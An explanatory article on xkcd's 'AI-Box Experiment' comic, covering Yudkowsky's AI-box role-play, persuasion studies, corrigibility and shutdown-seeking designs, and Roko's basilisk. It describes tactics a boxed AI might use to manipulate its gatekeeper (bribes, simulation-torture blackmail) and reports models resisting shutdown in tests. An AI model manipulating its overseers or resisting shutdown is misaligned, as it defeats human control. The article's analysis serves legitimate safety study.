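# xkcd 1450, "AI-Box Experiment": the comic, its joke and how readers took it

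## What is the AI-box experiment that the comic refers to?

xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment* (2014) is a comic strip about two people and a box that holds a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Randall Munroe, a physics graduate who worked on robots at NASA before he took up drawing full time, published it on 21 November 2014 as number 1450 of his webcomic xkcd. The strip also has a title text, the extra line that appears when a reader rests the mouse on an xkcd drawing; here it is a joke about Roko's basilisk, a separate argument about future AI.

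The strip takes its name from a role-play that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2002. Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, and the founder of LessWrong, a discussion site whose members have argued about his experiment for years. He was responding to people who repeatedly suggested that if nobody can be sure a superintelligence will be safe, its makers should run it in an AI box. This is a sealed computer system that lets the AI talk to people but not act on the outside world. The makers could question the AI, use its answers, and put off releasing it until they trusted it.

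Yudkowsky objected that the weak part of this arrangement is the person reading the screen. A box is only useful if somebody reads what the AI writes, and somebody has the power to open it. If the same person does both, an AI that wants to get out can manipulate that person instead of defeating the hardware. He argued that an AI that thinks faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal."

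The LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists some things such an AI might try. It could offer its keeper wealth and power, or claim to need outside resources to cure every disease. It could predict a disaster, wait for it to happen, and then point out that a free AI would have prevented it. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* describes a stranger tactic. The AI tells the keeper that it is running a trillion simulated people, each with memories of an ordinary life and each now deciding whether to open what looks like the AI's box. It threatens to torture everyone who refuses, forever. A keeper who believes this, and who cannot tell a real life from a simulated one, has to put the chance of being the real keeper at about one in a trillion. One defence is a fixed policy of ignoring such blackmail.

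Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself to test the common belief that a boxed AI was no threat because its keeper could always say no. If an ordinary human could talk a determined person into opening the box, that person had little reason to feel safe against a much cleverer AI.

### The rules

One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone decides whether the AI goes free. They talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resolve in advance never to give in, and may refuse for any reason or none, even by dropping out of character. But the gatekeeper must keep paying attention. Yudkowsky specifically rules out turning away from the screen to listen to classical music until the time is up.

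Within the story, the AI player may lie, flatter and threaten without the usual ethical limits on persuasion. The story also favors the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one, and the gatekeeper cannot then declare that it killed the patients. Even then, the gatekeeper can refuse to open the box. Outside the story, the AI player may not use real bribes or threats, and the only money allowed is a stake both players agreed to beforehand.

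The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count, nor does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. Afterwards, both players reveal only the outcome unless both consent to say more.

A real box would differ from the experiment in ways that help each side. Real keepers could walk away from an abusive or exhausting conversation, or consult a colleague. Critics have emphasized that gatekeepers in the experiment can't leave, since someone who has to sit through two hours of pressure might give in just to end it. But real keepers would have to hold out for years, against an opponent that could also win by trickery or by attacking the computer. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, which would be closer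 to how a serious project might be run, but said he lacked the time to play them.

### Five games and their secrecy

Yudkowsky played the first game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and the second against David McFadzean that July. He had promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box, but both let him out. The players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and Yudkowsky wrote down the rest of the rules after the second game. He reports that he had followed the AI player's half of the rules anyway.

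People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He had meant to play only against people who were really convinced that no AI could persuade them, and he thought these people seemed merely curious. But the money tempted him, and after checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two. Then he stopped, because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

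That makes three releases in five games. The five gatekeepers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to about 95%. Justin Corwin ran 26 further trials with no time limit. He approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to Yudkowsky. According to the LessWrong Wiki, the two men between them won release many times, but not every time.

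The secrecy has caused more argument than the score. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because he thinks a reader would pick out the argument that worked, decide that it would never have worked on them, and remain as confident as before. Without the transcript, readers can't dismiss the result this way. Secrecy also frees both players from worrying about embarrassment. He has since revealed almost nothing, beyond saying that there was no special trick.

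Critics reply that an experiment hardly counts as one if nobody can inspect it. Without a transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI player won by argument, by wearing the gatekeeper down, or by an appeal that would only work in a game. One comparison is with a conjuror, who hides the method and stops while the trick is still impressive, whereas a scientist would publish the method and repeat the demonstration on request. A commenter on the *AI-Box Experiment* page of explain xkcd, a reader-written wiki, asked how anyone knows that Yudkowsky succeeded. Another answered that the gatekeepers were identifiable people who had argued against him and agreed that he had won.

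That answer deals with the suspicion of fraud fairly well, though it does less to address the other complaint. The gatekeepers can vouch for the result, but nobody else can learn from it why they gave in, or whether someone guarding a real superintelligence would have done the same. People might plausibly open a pretend box for reasons that would matter little if the danger were real, such as interest in the story or a wish to make a point about AI risk. Yudkowsky concedes that the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence".

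### Some people, or anyone?

How strong the anecdotes are as evidence depends on the claim. They support the modest claim that some people who firmly expect to refuse can be persuaded, even by a human. The gatekeepers who took up the challenge had said that they could not imagine anything an AI might say to change their minds, so even a single release shows that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists.

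In the strip, a character makes a much larger claim, that a superintelligence "can convince anyone of anything". Five games cannot establish this, especially since all five gatekeepers faced the same request and two of them refused to the end. Those refusals don't disprove the claim either, because Yudkowsky is not a superintelligence.

Relying on a box could be a mistake even if most gatekeepers would refuse to open it. If twenty people on a project could each open the box, the AI needs to persuade only one of them, once. Yudkowsky concluded that effort should go into what he calls Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals are good for people, so that nobody has to depend on keeping it locked up.

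### What researchers have measured

Evidence on how persuasive machines are has improved greatly since 2025, though it comes from easier tasks than persuading someone to let an AI out of a box. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three that measured opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI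 models shifted it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

This is solid evidence that AI can change many minds in a quarter of an hour, and the researchers published their data and a sample of the conversations. But it falls far short of showing that AI can convince "anyone of anything". Roughly half of the opponents were not won over, although moving a slider had no consequences for them and none of them had vowed to resist. They also did not know whether they were talking to a machine, which a gatekeeper always does. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less in the AI-box experiment, because the gatekeeper needs to open the box only once.

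The models' advantage came from writing more, and faster, than a human playing the AI could. They wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Yudkowsky's games may therefore understate what a real AI could do through the same text channel.

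It is harder to say whether persuasion keeps growing as models improve. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that a tenfold increase in model scale, measured by training computation, went with a gain in persuasion of only about 1.6 points. But two versions of the same model, equal in scale but trained differently, were 3.5 points apart. Scale is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive models can become, and a trend fitted to the models of early 2025 is a poor basis for predicting how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

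The laboratory results also may not fully carry over to ordinary life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, guesses that across all kinds of influence, current systems fall between a median human and a median professional. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has appeared outside them.

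A gatekeeper knows in advance that the AI will try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested the effect of such a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling participants which way the AI would argue made no significant difference.

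The other finding concerns actions rather than opinions, which matters because a gatekeeper has to act to let the AI out. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, and most of that effect came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Signing a petition takes little effort, and a gatekeeper who has sworn to keep the box shut is very different from a sympathiser, so the result doesn't show whether an AI could persuade such a gatekeeper. It does suggest that a gatekeeper who already half wants to let the AI out is a greater risk.

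## What happens in the comic, and how does it reverse the experiment?

The strip has eight panels and two human stick figures. Readers call them Cueball, who has a blank round head, and Black Hat, who wears a flat black hat. They stand beside a laptop connected by a wire to a box. Black Hat asks what is in the box, and Cueball answers, "The AI-Box Experiment."

The second panel is a close-up of the box, labeled "Superintelligent AI" and, below that, "Do not open". Cueball explains from outside the frame that such an AI can convince anyone of anything, so nobody could contain it once it can talk to them. In the next panel he turns toward the box and adds, "It can always convince us to let it out of the box." Black Hat, already walking past him, says, "Cool. Let's open it."

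Cueball cries "No, wait!!", but Black Hat has picked up the box, pulling it free of the wire, and is shaking the AI out. The AI is a small glowing black star, rather like an asterisk, and it floats to a spot above the laptop. It says, "hey. i liked that box. put me back." Characters in xkcd normally talk in small capitals, but the AI's words are in lower case, white on a patch of starry sky. Black Hat, who has closed the box and is holding it in both hands, says "No."

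In the sixth panel, the background turns black and the star blazes. Cueball covers his face. The AI says "LET ME BACK INTO THE BOX" in huge square capitals, and Black Hat lifts the lid again and shouts "Aaa! OK!!!" The darkness and the glare vanish, and the AI flies back in with a "Shoop". In the last panel, the two men look down at the closed box and say nothing.

The AI ends up more isolated than it began, because nobody has plugged the wire back in and the laptop was presumably how it talked to people. This counts against one reader's suggestion that the AI wanted the box for its connection to the laptop and, through it, the world's information systems.

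### The strip beside the experiment

Yudkowsky's experiment consists of two people typing to each other, with no actual AI or box. Munroe's comic has both. According to explain xkcd's *1450*, the box looks fairly light and has a simple lift-off lid. That lid and the label seem to be the project's only security.

| | The experiment | The strip |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | A person playing a superintelligence | An actual superintelligence |
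| What the AI wants | To get out | To get back in |
| What the gatekeeper wants | To keep the AI in | Black Hat lets it out, then refuses to let it back in |
| How the AI applies pressure | Typed text | Speech and a blaze of light |
| How long it takes | At least two hours, unless the gatekeeper gives in sooner | Two short speeches, fourteen words in all |
| When the AI wins | When the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it | When Black Hat opens the box to take it back |

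Cueball argues that nobody could contain the AI because it can talk, can convince anyone, and can always get someone to open the box. This follows only if the AI also wants to leave, which he assumes without saying. Munroe keeps the AI's ability to get its way, and it overcomes a flat refusal within one panel. But he drops the desire to leave, so the AI uses its power to get itself locked up again.

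The AI therefore ends the strip inside a closed box, having won completely. This could not happen in Yudkowsky's game, where an AI still in its box when time runs out has lost.

The opening panel may hint at this. The AI is wired to a laptop, so it can presumably talk, and by Cueball's reasoning it could have talked its way out by now, yet it is still in the box. One reader on explain xkcd proposed that it had already convinced nearly everyone that letting it out would endanger the world. The drawing doesn't settle the matter, since the two men might have switched the AI on five minutes earlier. Munroe gives no motive beyond "i liked that box", and readers have suggested others, from a wish to protect humanity to the influence of the internet's cats, which also like sitting in boxes.

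The strip reminded another reader of the "useless box", a novelty machine with a single switch. When someone turns it on, a small arm comes out, turns the switch off and goes back inside. The strip's plot is much the same, except that the AI has to get a person to put it back in the box.

### Why it has to be Black Hat

Cueball is a generic figure who can be a different person in every strip, while Black Hat is always the same man. He causes confusion and harm for his own entertainment. According to explain xkcd's *Black Hat* page, Munroe discussed in a talk at Dartmouth why he wanted a separate "asshole" character. Munroe based Black Hat on Aram, a character from the discontinued webcomic *Men in Hats* who made insulting remarks with very little emotion. Readers also call Black Hat a "classhole", a word Munroe took from a friend.

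With an ordinary gatekeeper, Munroe would first have had to find a way to get the box open. Yudkowsky's experiment is about that step, and nobody outside the experiment has seen him do it. Black Hat removes the problem in four words, with no help from the AI. He has just heard that the thing in the box is too dangerous to release, and he treats this as a reason to release it.

Black Hat would not qualify as a gatekeeper under the rules of the experiment. Yudkowsky specifies that the gatekeeper has both the right and the physical ability to free the AI, and by default knows the AI project intimately. He notes that if security were lax enough, a real AI could escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", but he sets this case aside because it isn't what he wants to test. Black Hat is much closer to the janitor. He has to ask what is in the box, nobody has given him authority over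 it, and he can open it only because he happens to be standing there. Cueball has the determination that the experiment requires of a gatekeeper, but he can't keep the box closed because Black Hat is holding it.

The second half of the joke also depends on Black Hat. Cueball would gladly put the AI back in the box, so the AI would not need to persuade him. Black Hat does the opposite of what anyone asks. He opens the box despite a label telling him not to, and when the AI politely asks him to put it back, he refuses without giving a reason. He is about the hardest character in xkcd to persuade, which makes his surrender more impressive than Cueball's would be. A day after publication, one reader wondered whether this was the first time anything had convinced Black Hat to act against his nature. In 2017, another added the AI to a very short list of characters who can stand up to him, alongside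 Danish, his equally cruel girlfriend.

### Is Black Hat persuaded or threatened?

On the day the strip came out, readers on explain xkcd began arguing about whether the AI persuaded Black Hat or coerced him. The wiki's explanation describes the AI as showing its superintelligence by "convincing even Black Hat", but adds that it may simply have threatened or tormented him.

One commenter objected to the word "persuaded", arguing that the bright light was a scare tactic and therefore coercion, whether or not the AI could have hurt anyone. Another replied by asking what persuasion by a superintelligence would look like. Munroe presumably could not write a superintelligent argument, this commenter suggested, so he used "glowy special effects", a common visual shorthand for a miracle. A third reader still thought Black Hat looked frightened of the voice.

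The reply is right that no writer can supply the arguments of a character who argues better than any human could. If Munroe had written a speech for the AI, readers could have objected that it wouldn't have worked on them. Yudkowsky keeps his transcripts secret for much the same reason. On this reading, Munroe shows a flash of light in place of the winning argument.

The drawing fits the threat reading better, though. The AI gives no reasons, and its second speech is just a louder version of its first. Black Hat screams before he agrees. Cueball also covers his face, although the AI wants nothing from him, which suggests he is reacting to glare rather than to a convincing argument. It also seems odd that a master of persuasion would try a direct request on someone as contrary as Black Hat, when it might have begged him to leave it outside. Part of the joke may be that Cueball worries about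 irresistible arguments, but the superintelligence gets its way by shouting.

If we allow for the reversed direction, Black Hat's surrender would probably count as a win for the AI on either reading, even the one in which it threatens him. Yudkowsky requires the gatekeeper to "really, voluntarily let it out", but his rules allow threats made within the story, as *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* confirms. The rules exclude releases that the gatekeeper did not intend. Someone who opens a box because he is terrified still knows that he is opening it.

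The bigger departure from the rules is that the AI has already left the box. Yudkowsky wanted to know what a superintelligence could do to a person through text alone. A boxed AI can describe a terrible threat, but its keeper can always decide not to believe it. Black Hat can't dismiss the threat that way, because the AI is floating in front of him and has just turned the room black. So if he gives in out of fear, that is some evidence of how powerful a superintelligence at large would be, but very little evidence for Cueball's claim, which was about what it could do by talking.

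Even outside the box, the AI seems to need help. One reader reasoned on the first morning that the glowing orb must be unable to affect physical objects, or it would have lifted the lid itself. Munroe never states such a limit, and the AI may just prefer to ask. But the plot relies on something like it, since Black Hat remains a gatekeeper after the escape only because the AI wants something he is holding.

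### Munroe's later returns to the idea

Munroe does not appear to have commented publicly on the meaning of strip 1450. Readers have had to guess where he got the idea, and one asked whether the previous night's episode of the television series *Elementary* had inspired it. The best available evidence of his attitude is his other comics and writing.

Munroe returned to the AI box within a year, in the title text of xkcd 1601, *Isolation*, published on 9 November 2015. In the comic's six panels, dated from 1840 to 2015, Cueball complains that books, newspapers, magazines, television, the Walkman and phones have ended conversation. Megan, another regular stick figure, looks up from her phone and tells him that it has been two centuries and he should take a hint. The title text extends the complaint to 2060, when the "gregarious superintelligent AI, happily talking its way out of a box" is a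 relic and people lament that the new quantum minds are too absorbed in simulating universes to notice that they are in boxes.

Here the AI's escape, the catastrophe that Yudkowsky's experiment warns about, has become a fond memory of more sociable times. explain xkcd's *1601* interprets the escaped AI as friendly and fond of company. That goes a little beyond the text, which describes the AI as cheerful but leaves out what it did after escaping. The new minds also add a twist to strip 1450, where Munroe had already drawn an AI that preferred to stay in its box. These minds have no preference because they have never noticed the box.

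Strip 2635, *Superintelligent AIs*, followed in June 2022. Three small glowing AIs hover over Cueball and Megan. One is explaining what Alan Turing really meant by his test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Another has a new, three-track version of the trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway tram. The third begins, "But suppose the AI in the box told the human that..." According to the caption, nobody should have been surprised, since AI researchers created all these AIs. As explain xkcd's *2635* points out, the AIs are apparently free to go where they like, yet one of them is still discussing the AI box as a hypothetical.

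The title text of that strip reverses a famous line from *Jurassic Park*, in which a mathematician accuses the park's scientists of being so preoccupied with whether they could that they never asked whether they should. In Munroe's version, the scientists worried so much about whether they should that they "didn't stop to think if they could". Munroe is teasing people who spend a lot of time on the ethics of machines they have not yet built. In both later strips, the AIs are harmless or at worst tiresome, and the humans look silly.

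This doesn't show that Munroe thinks AI is nothing to worry about. He does like to deflate grand disasters. In *Robot Apocalypse*, an answer to a reader's question about how long humanity would last, he predicts that the robots would mostly break down or get stuck against walls, drawing, he says, on his own experience with robots. But that piece explicitly assumes no technological advances, so it has little bearing on a superintelligence. The title text of strip 1968, *Robot Future*, is more sober. The speaker, presumably Munroe, observes that flying robots already kill people, and worries less about how powerful the machines are than about "who the machines give power to" (explain xkcd, *1968*).

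## Would an AI that wants to stay in its box be safe?

Readers on explain xkcd disagree about why the AI in xkcd 1450 wants to go back into its box. The motive matters because an AI that stays inside for people's sake would probably treat them better than one that just enjoys being there.

The wiki's explanation suggests that the AI may want to protect people from itself, which would make it the Friendly AI that Yudkowsky hopes for. It does go back into its box at the first opportunity, and it apparently does no lasting damage. But it never warns anyone, and it frightens two people to get its way. The theory is also awkward because a Friendly AI is supposed to need no confinement. A kind AI might still doubt its own judgement, or worry about what someone like Black Hat would ask of it, but Munroe gives no hint of either.

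Another reader proposed the reverse, that the AI is protecting itself from people because it knows it is better than they are. Black Hat has just shaken it out of its home, so it has some reason to want protection. But it can make him scream with six words, which suggests it has little to fear from him, and a loose lid would be poor protection anyway. The unplugged wire already counts against the theory that the AI misses its connection to the laptop, and so does the fact that it ignores the laptop while hovering directly above it.

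The remaining motive is the one the AI states, that it liked the box. One reader joked that the AI doesn't like to think outside the box. Another noted that it could surely have spoken through such flimsy walls, and that contentment would explain why it didn't. This reading has the most support in the strip, but it is not very reassuring, because an AI that likes its box has no particular reason to care what happens to anyone outside.

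One reader did find the strip reassuring. Critics of Friendly AI say that a powerful enough AI could throw off any limit on its behavior, and defenders answer that an AI with good goals would not want to, and would use its power to keep those goals. This reader thought the strip illustrated the defenders' answer, since the AI could escape but thwarts attempts to remove it from the box. But the argument works equally well for bad goals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that almost any rational agent has a reason to preserve its current goals, because it will achieve them less well if somebody changes them. A superintelligence's resistance to change should therefore reassure people only if its makers chose the right goal.

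### An oracle that wants to stay put

The wiki connects the strip with a serious proposal about oracle AI, an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, analyses ways of controlling such an AI. Besides boxing, which limits what the AI can do, the paper discusses motivational control, which shapes what it wants. An oracle controlled this way would stay in its box because leaving would go against its goals, so its makers would depend less on the box itself and on a strong-willed gatekeeper.

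Such a goal is attractive because it might be easier to specify. To release a superintelligence safely, its makers would need an exact, formal account of what is good for people that holds up even in situations nobody had thought of. For an oracle, they would need to define the box, what counts as staying in it, and what counts as answering a question. If that is easier, people might learn to build a safe question-answering AI well before a safe AI that acts freely.

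According to the paper's abstract, even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An oracle could fully obey an instruction to stay in its box and still manipulate whoever reads its answers, which was Yudkowsky's original worry about boxes.

### From liking a box to controlling the world

In LessWrong's thread about the strip, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one commenter found the joke funnier after realising that an AI whose goal was to stay in a box "might still want to take over the Universe." Yudkowsky agreed, writing that an oracle that will "manipulate outside events to prevent it from ever leaving the box" is a poor design because it implies setting up another AI outside to keep the oracle in. The makers would then still have an unboxed superintelligence.

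Suppose an AI wants to stay in its box for as long as possible, but somebody might lift the lid. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the AI has about a 37% chance of lasting a century undisturbed. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.01% would raise that to 99%. The threats, such as curious visitors, rival projects, burglars and a leaking roof, are all outside, so the AI has to influence the world beyond the box to deal with them. If it cares about nothing out there, it has no reason to prefer a gentle method to a drastic one that works slightly better.

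A commenter called philh continued the story past the last panel. In an hour or so, the AI comes out again for ten minutes and sets off events that destroy all life on Earth, so that nobody can ever open the box again. It accepts ten minutes outside in exchange for an undisturbed eternity inside. This AI kills people because they open boxes, and it need not bear them any ill will.

TobyBartels, another commenter, agreed but thought the second trip was unnecessary, because the outing Munroe drew is already the intervention. The outburst fits the pattern, since a person stands between the AI and the box, and the AI uses its power over him until he gives in. It may also have made the AI less likely to be let out again, because anyone who had seen that blaze would hesitate to reopen the box.

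Still, the AI doesn't act much like a ruthless planner. It asks politely first, then settles for a box with a loose lid, even with Black Hat nearby. Philh's ending follows only if the AI wants to make its stay in the box as certain as possible. An AI content with a fairly good chance of staying there would stop much sooner, but its makers would have to build in that restraint, because a goal that only mentions the box doesn't include it.

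The ending also assumes that the AI wants only to stay in its box. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises this objection to similar claims about self-preservation, arguing that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that some of these could outweigh its wish to protect itself. An oracle that also wanted to answer questions would need people to ask them, so it might keep a few people alive, though not necessarily in good conditions.

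### AIs that want to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) defends a closely related design, an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. The makers put obstacles in the way and remove them once the AI has done some useful work. The obstacles can also act as a tripwire. If the makers worry that the AI will learn to get onto the internet, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website, so that an AI that gets online will switch itself off. Like an oracle's goal, shutdown is relatively easy to specify. A programmer could define it as computer use below a set level, whereas nobody can define human flourishing precisely.

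Yudkowsky's objection to the oracle has a counterpart for an AI that wants to stay in its box. It appears in *Corrigibility*, a paper he wrote with Soares and two others, which his institute, MIRI, announced a month before the strip appeared (*New paper*, 2014). *Corrigibility* considers an AI with an ordinary task and a shutdown button, and proves that if the AI values shutdown too highly, it will accept a loss to get the button pressed.

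Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values doing its task at 10 and being shut down at 20. If it behaves well, there is a 10% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button, so good behavior is worth 11 on average (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20). Causing trouble lowers the value of the task to 9 but raises the chance of shutdown to 60%, so it is worth 15.6 (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 20), and the AI chooses it. Programmers install such a button to stop an AI that is doing harm, so an AI that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button itself has a motive to do harm on purpose.

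If the AI values shutdown too little, it has the opposite incentive and tries to keep people away from the button. Soares and colleagues explored making the two outcomes equally valuable, so that the AI is indifferent between them. If both are worth 10, behaving well is worth 10 and causing trouble only 9.6. They did not regard this as a full solution, and the problem remains hard. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a button press, even when they have to give something up to do so. The AI in the strip is not indifferent to its box, because an indifferent AI would have waited outside it for somebody to decide what to do.

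Goldstein and Robinson reply that manipulation is a sign of badly designed obstacles, and that people can survive this mistake and learn from it. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing ones to get itself switched off, its makers can switch it off and adjust the next version. They could also punish misbehavior with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI running at too low a level to do anything, so that doing its job would get it fully shut down sooner. This reply is convincing for disturbing pictures but less so for a superintelligence, whose first attempt to alarm people might do damage that no later version could undo. Goldstein and Robinson accept that suitable obstacles might be impossible in that case, but they doubt that anyone could easily show it.

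They have a better reply about what happens once the AI succeeds. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it may keep making and counting them until it is competing with humanity for resources. They call this pattern entrenchment. A shutdown-seeking AI can't entrench itself after it succeeds, because it is no longer running. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because, as Descartes argued, anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. It could still take precautions before shutting down, but trying to disempower humanity first would risk provoking people into stopping it, when it could simply have pressed the button.

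This reply doesn't show that the AI in the box would be safe. Once it is back inside, it still exists and could later lose what it wants. Goldstein and Robinson see a similar danger in temporary shutdown, since an AI that expected to be turned back on might first set up defenses against anyone who would permanently disable it while it was off. An AI that wants to stay in its box always has that kind of reason to defend itself. Wanting to be shut down therefore looks like a safer goal, provided that shutdown is quick and easy.

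*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) supports giving an AI the goal of being shut down, as a failsafe on top of other safety measures, but lists several ways this could go wrong. The AI might blow up the world to end itself, launch other AIs to make sure that it had really stopped, or first rearrange the world so that its plan could not fail. Conitzer proposes a box within a box. The inner box is deliberately weak, with an off switch just outside it, and the outer box is as strong as possible. Any AI capable of something dangerous should be able to reach the switch, and should press it before doing anything else.

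This would guarantee safety only if the makers foresaw every dangerous ability and tested an AI strong enough to reach the switch before they built a dangerous one. The AI would also have to press the switch at once, and people would then have to stop building stronger AIs. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". Even an AI trained to seek shutdown might not press the switch. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an AI could come to value the steps toward shutdown for their own sake and stay on to keep taking them.

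Tests of real models have mostly looked for the opposite fault, resistance to shutdown. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude 4 model had resisted a planned shutdown in a fictional scenario. Thorstad also reviews a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which the three most capable of thirteen models resisted 88% to 95% of the time when a shutdown would have interrupted their task. An instruction to comply cut resistance to 2% or less in two of them, and the third reached 2% only with the most forceful wording. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by making the request clearer or explaining the reason for it. Developers have since released newer models, and nothing important was at stake in Schlatter's task, so these results are weak evidence about what an AI would do in a real emergency.

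## What does the title text about Roko's basilisk mean, and how did people react?

In the title text of strip 1450, the speaker says he is working to create a superintelligence that will forever torture anyone who has "failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people." The line has little to do with the drawing. It refers to an argument that a LessWrong member called Roko posted in July 2010, about an AI that threatens people before it exists.

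### Roko's argument

Roko started from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, and in particular from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way end up with $1 each.

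But suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself. Both will make the same choice, so they get either $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, she should still defect, because neither player's choice causes the other's. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, which lets two players cooperate if both follow it and each knows that the other does.

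Such players don't have to communicate, or even be alive at the same time. Roko noticed that this seemed to make blackmail possible as well. In the example on LessWrong's page about the basilisk, Alice lives now and Bob is a program that will run in the future. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice knows Bob's code exactly and is certain he will exist, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money.

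Roko put a benevolent superintelligence in Bob's place. Its goal would be what Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people had thought it through. About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI might have saved them, so it would want people to build it as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore commit itself to punishing anyone who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. If they had died before the AI was built, it could punish simulations of them.

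The AI would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they had the best chance of predicting what it would do and responding to the threat. Reading the post was therefore supposed to put the reader in danger, so the argument was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

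Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal, and proposed replacing it with one that could not punish people for helping too little. Many later accounts instead present his argument as an appeal for money, in which people must fund AI research or face torture. When a commenter said that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to Yudkowsky's institute than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

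The mistake is understandable, though, because the post also told frightened donors how to appease the AI. RationalWiki, which is sharply critical of LessWrong, explains in *Roko's basilisk* that Roko relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of the universe. On this reasoning, a donor could meet the AI's demand just by buying a ticket and firmly resolving to give any winnings to AI research.

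### Why the threat is empty

By the time the AI exists, people have already helped create it or failed to. Torturing those who failed would use resources and could not make the AI exist any sooner. The AI benefits only from people believing the threat beforehand, so it gains nothing by carrying it out.

This settles the matter under causal decision theory. However, a follower of timeless decision theory might carry out a threat even when doing so leaves it worse off, for the same reason that it would keep a promise in that situation. Yudkowsky replied in 2014 that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't torture anyone. The AI has a reason to follow through only if its victims can tell a real commitment from a bluff. Alice can tell because she has Bob's code, but nobody has the code of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that no one on Earth, himself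 included, knew enough to become a victim of this kind of blackmail, even on purpose.

People can also refuse to give in, which makes threatening them pointless. In the LessWrong thread about the strip, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a commenter called Jiro objected that the AI might commit itself to punishing even those who refuse. It would lose a little by torturing them, but its known ruthlessness would frighten others into helping. Jiro compared this to terrorists whose fanaticism makes their threats more credible. But terrorists are credible because people can see what they have done. An AI that nobody has built has no such record, so Jiro's version has the same problem, that people today can't check what the AI would do.

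Yudkowsky also denied that an AI that tortured people for not helping it could count as Friendly. He said that if he expected a design to behave that way, he would build a different one.

### The ban and the story that spread

Yudkowsky had sounded different in 2010, when he called Roko an idiot in the comments under the post and told readers, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours of the post going up. He wrote in his notice that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and Roko had mentioned someone at Yudkowsky's institute who had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky then banned the topic from LessWrong. Roko deleted everything else he had written there and left, and later wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas.

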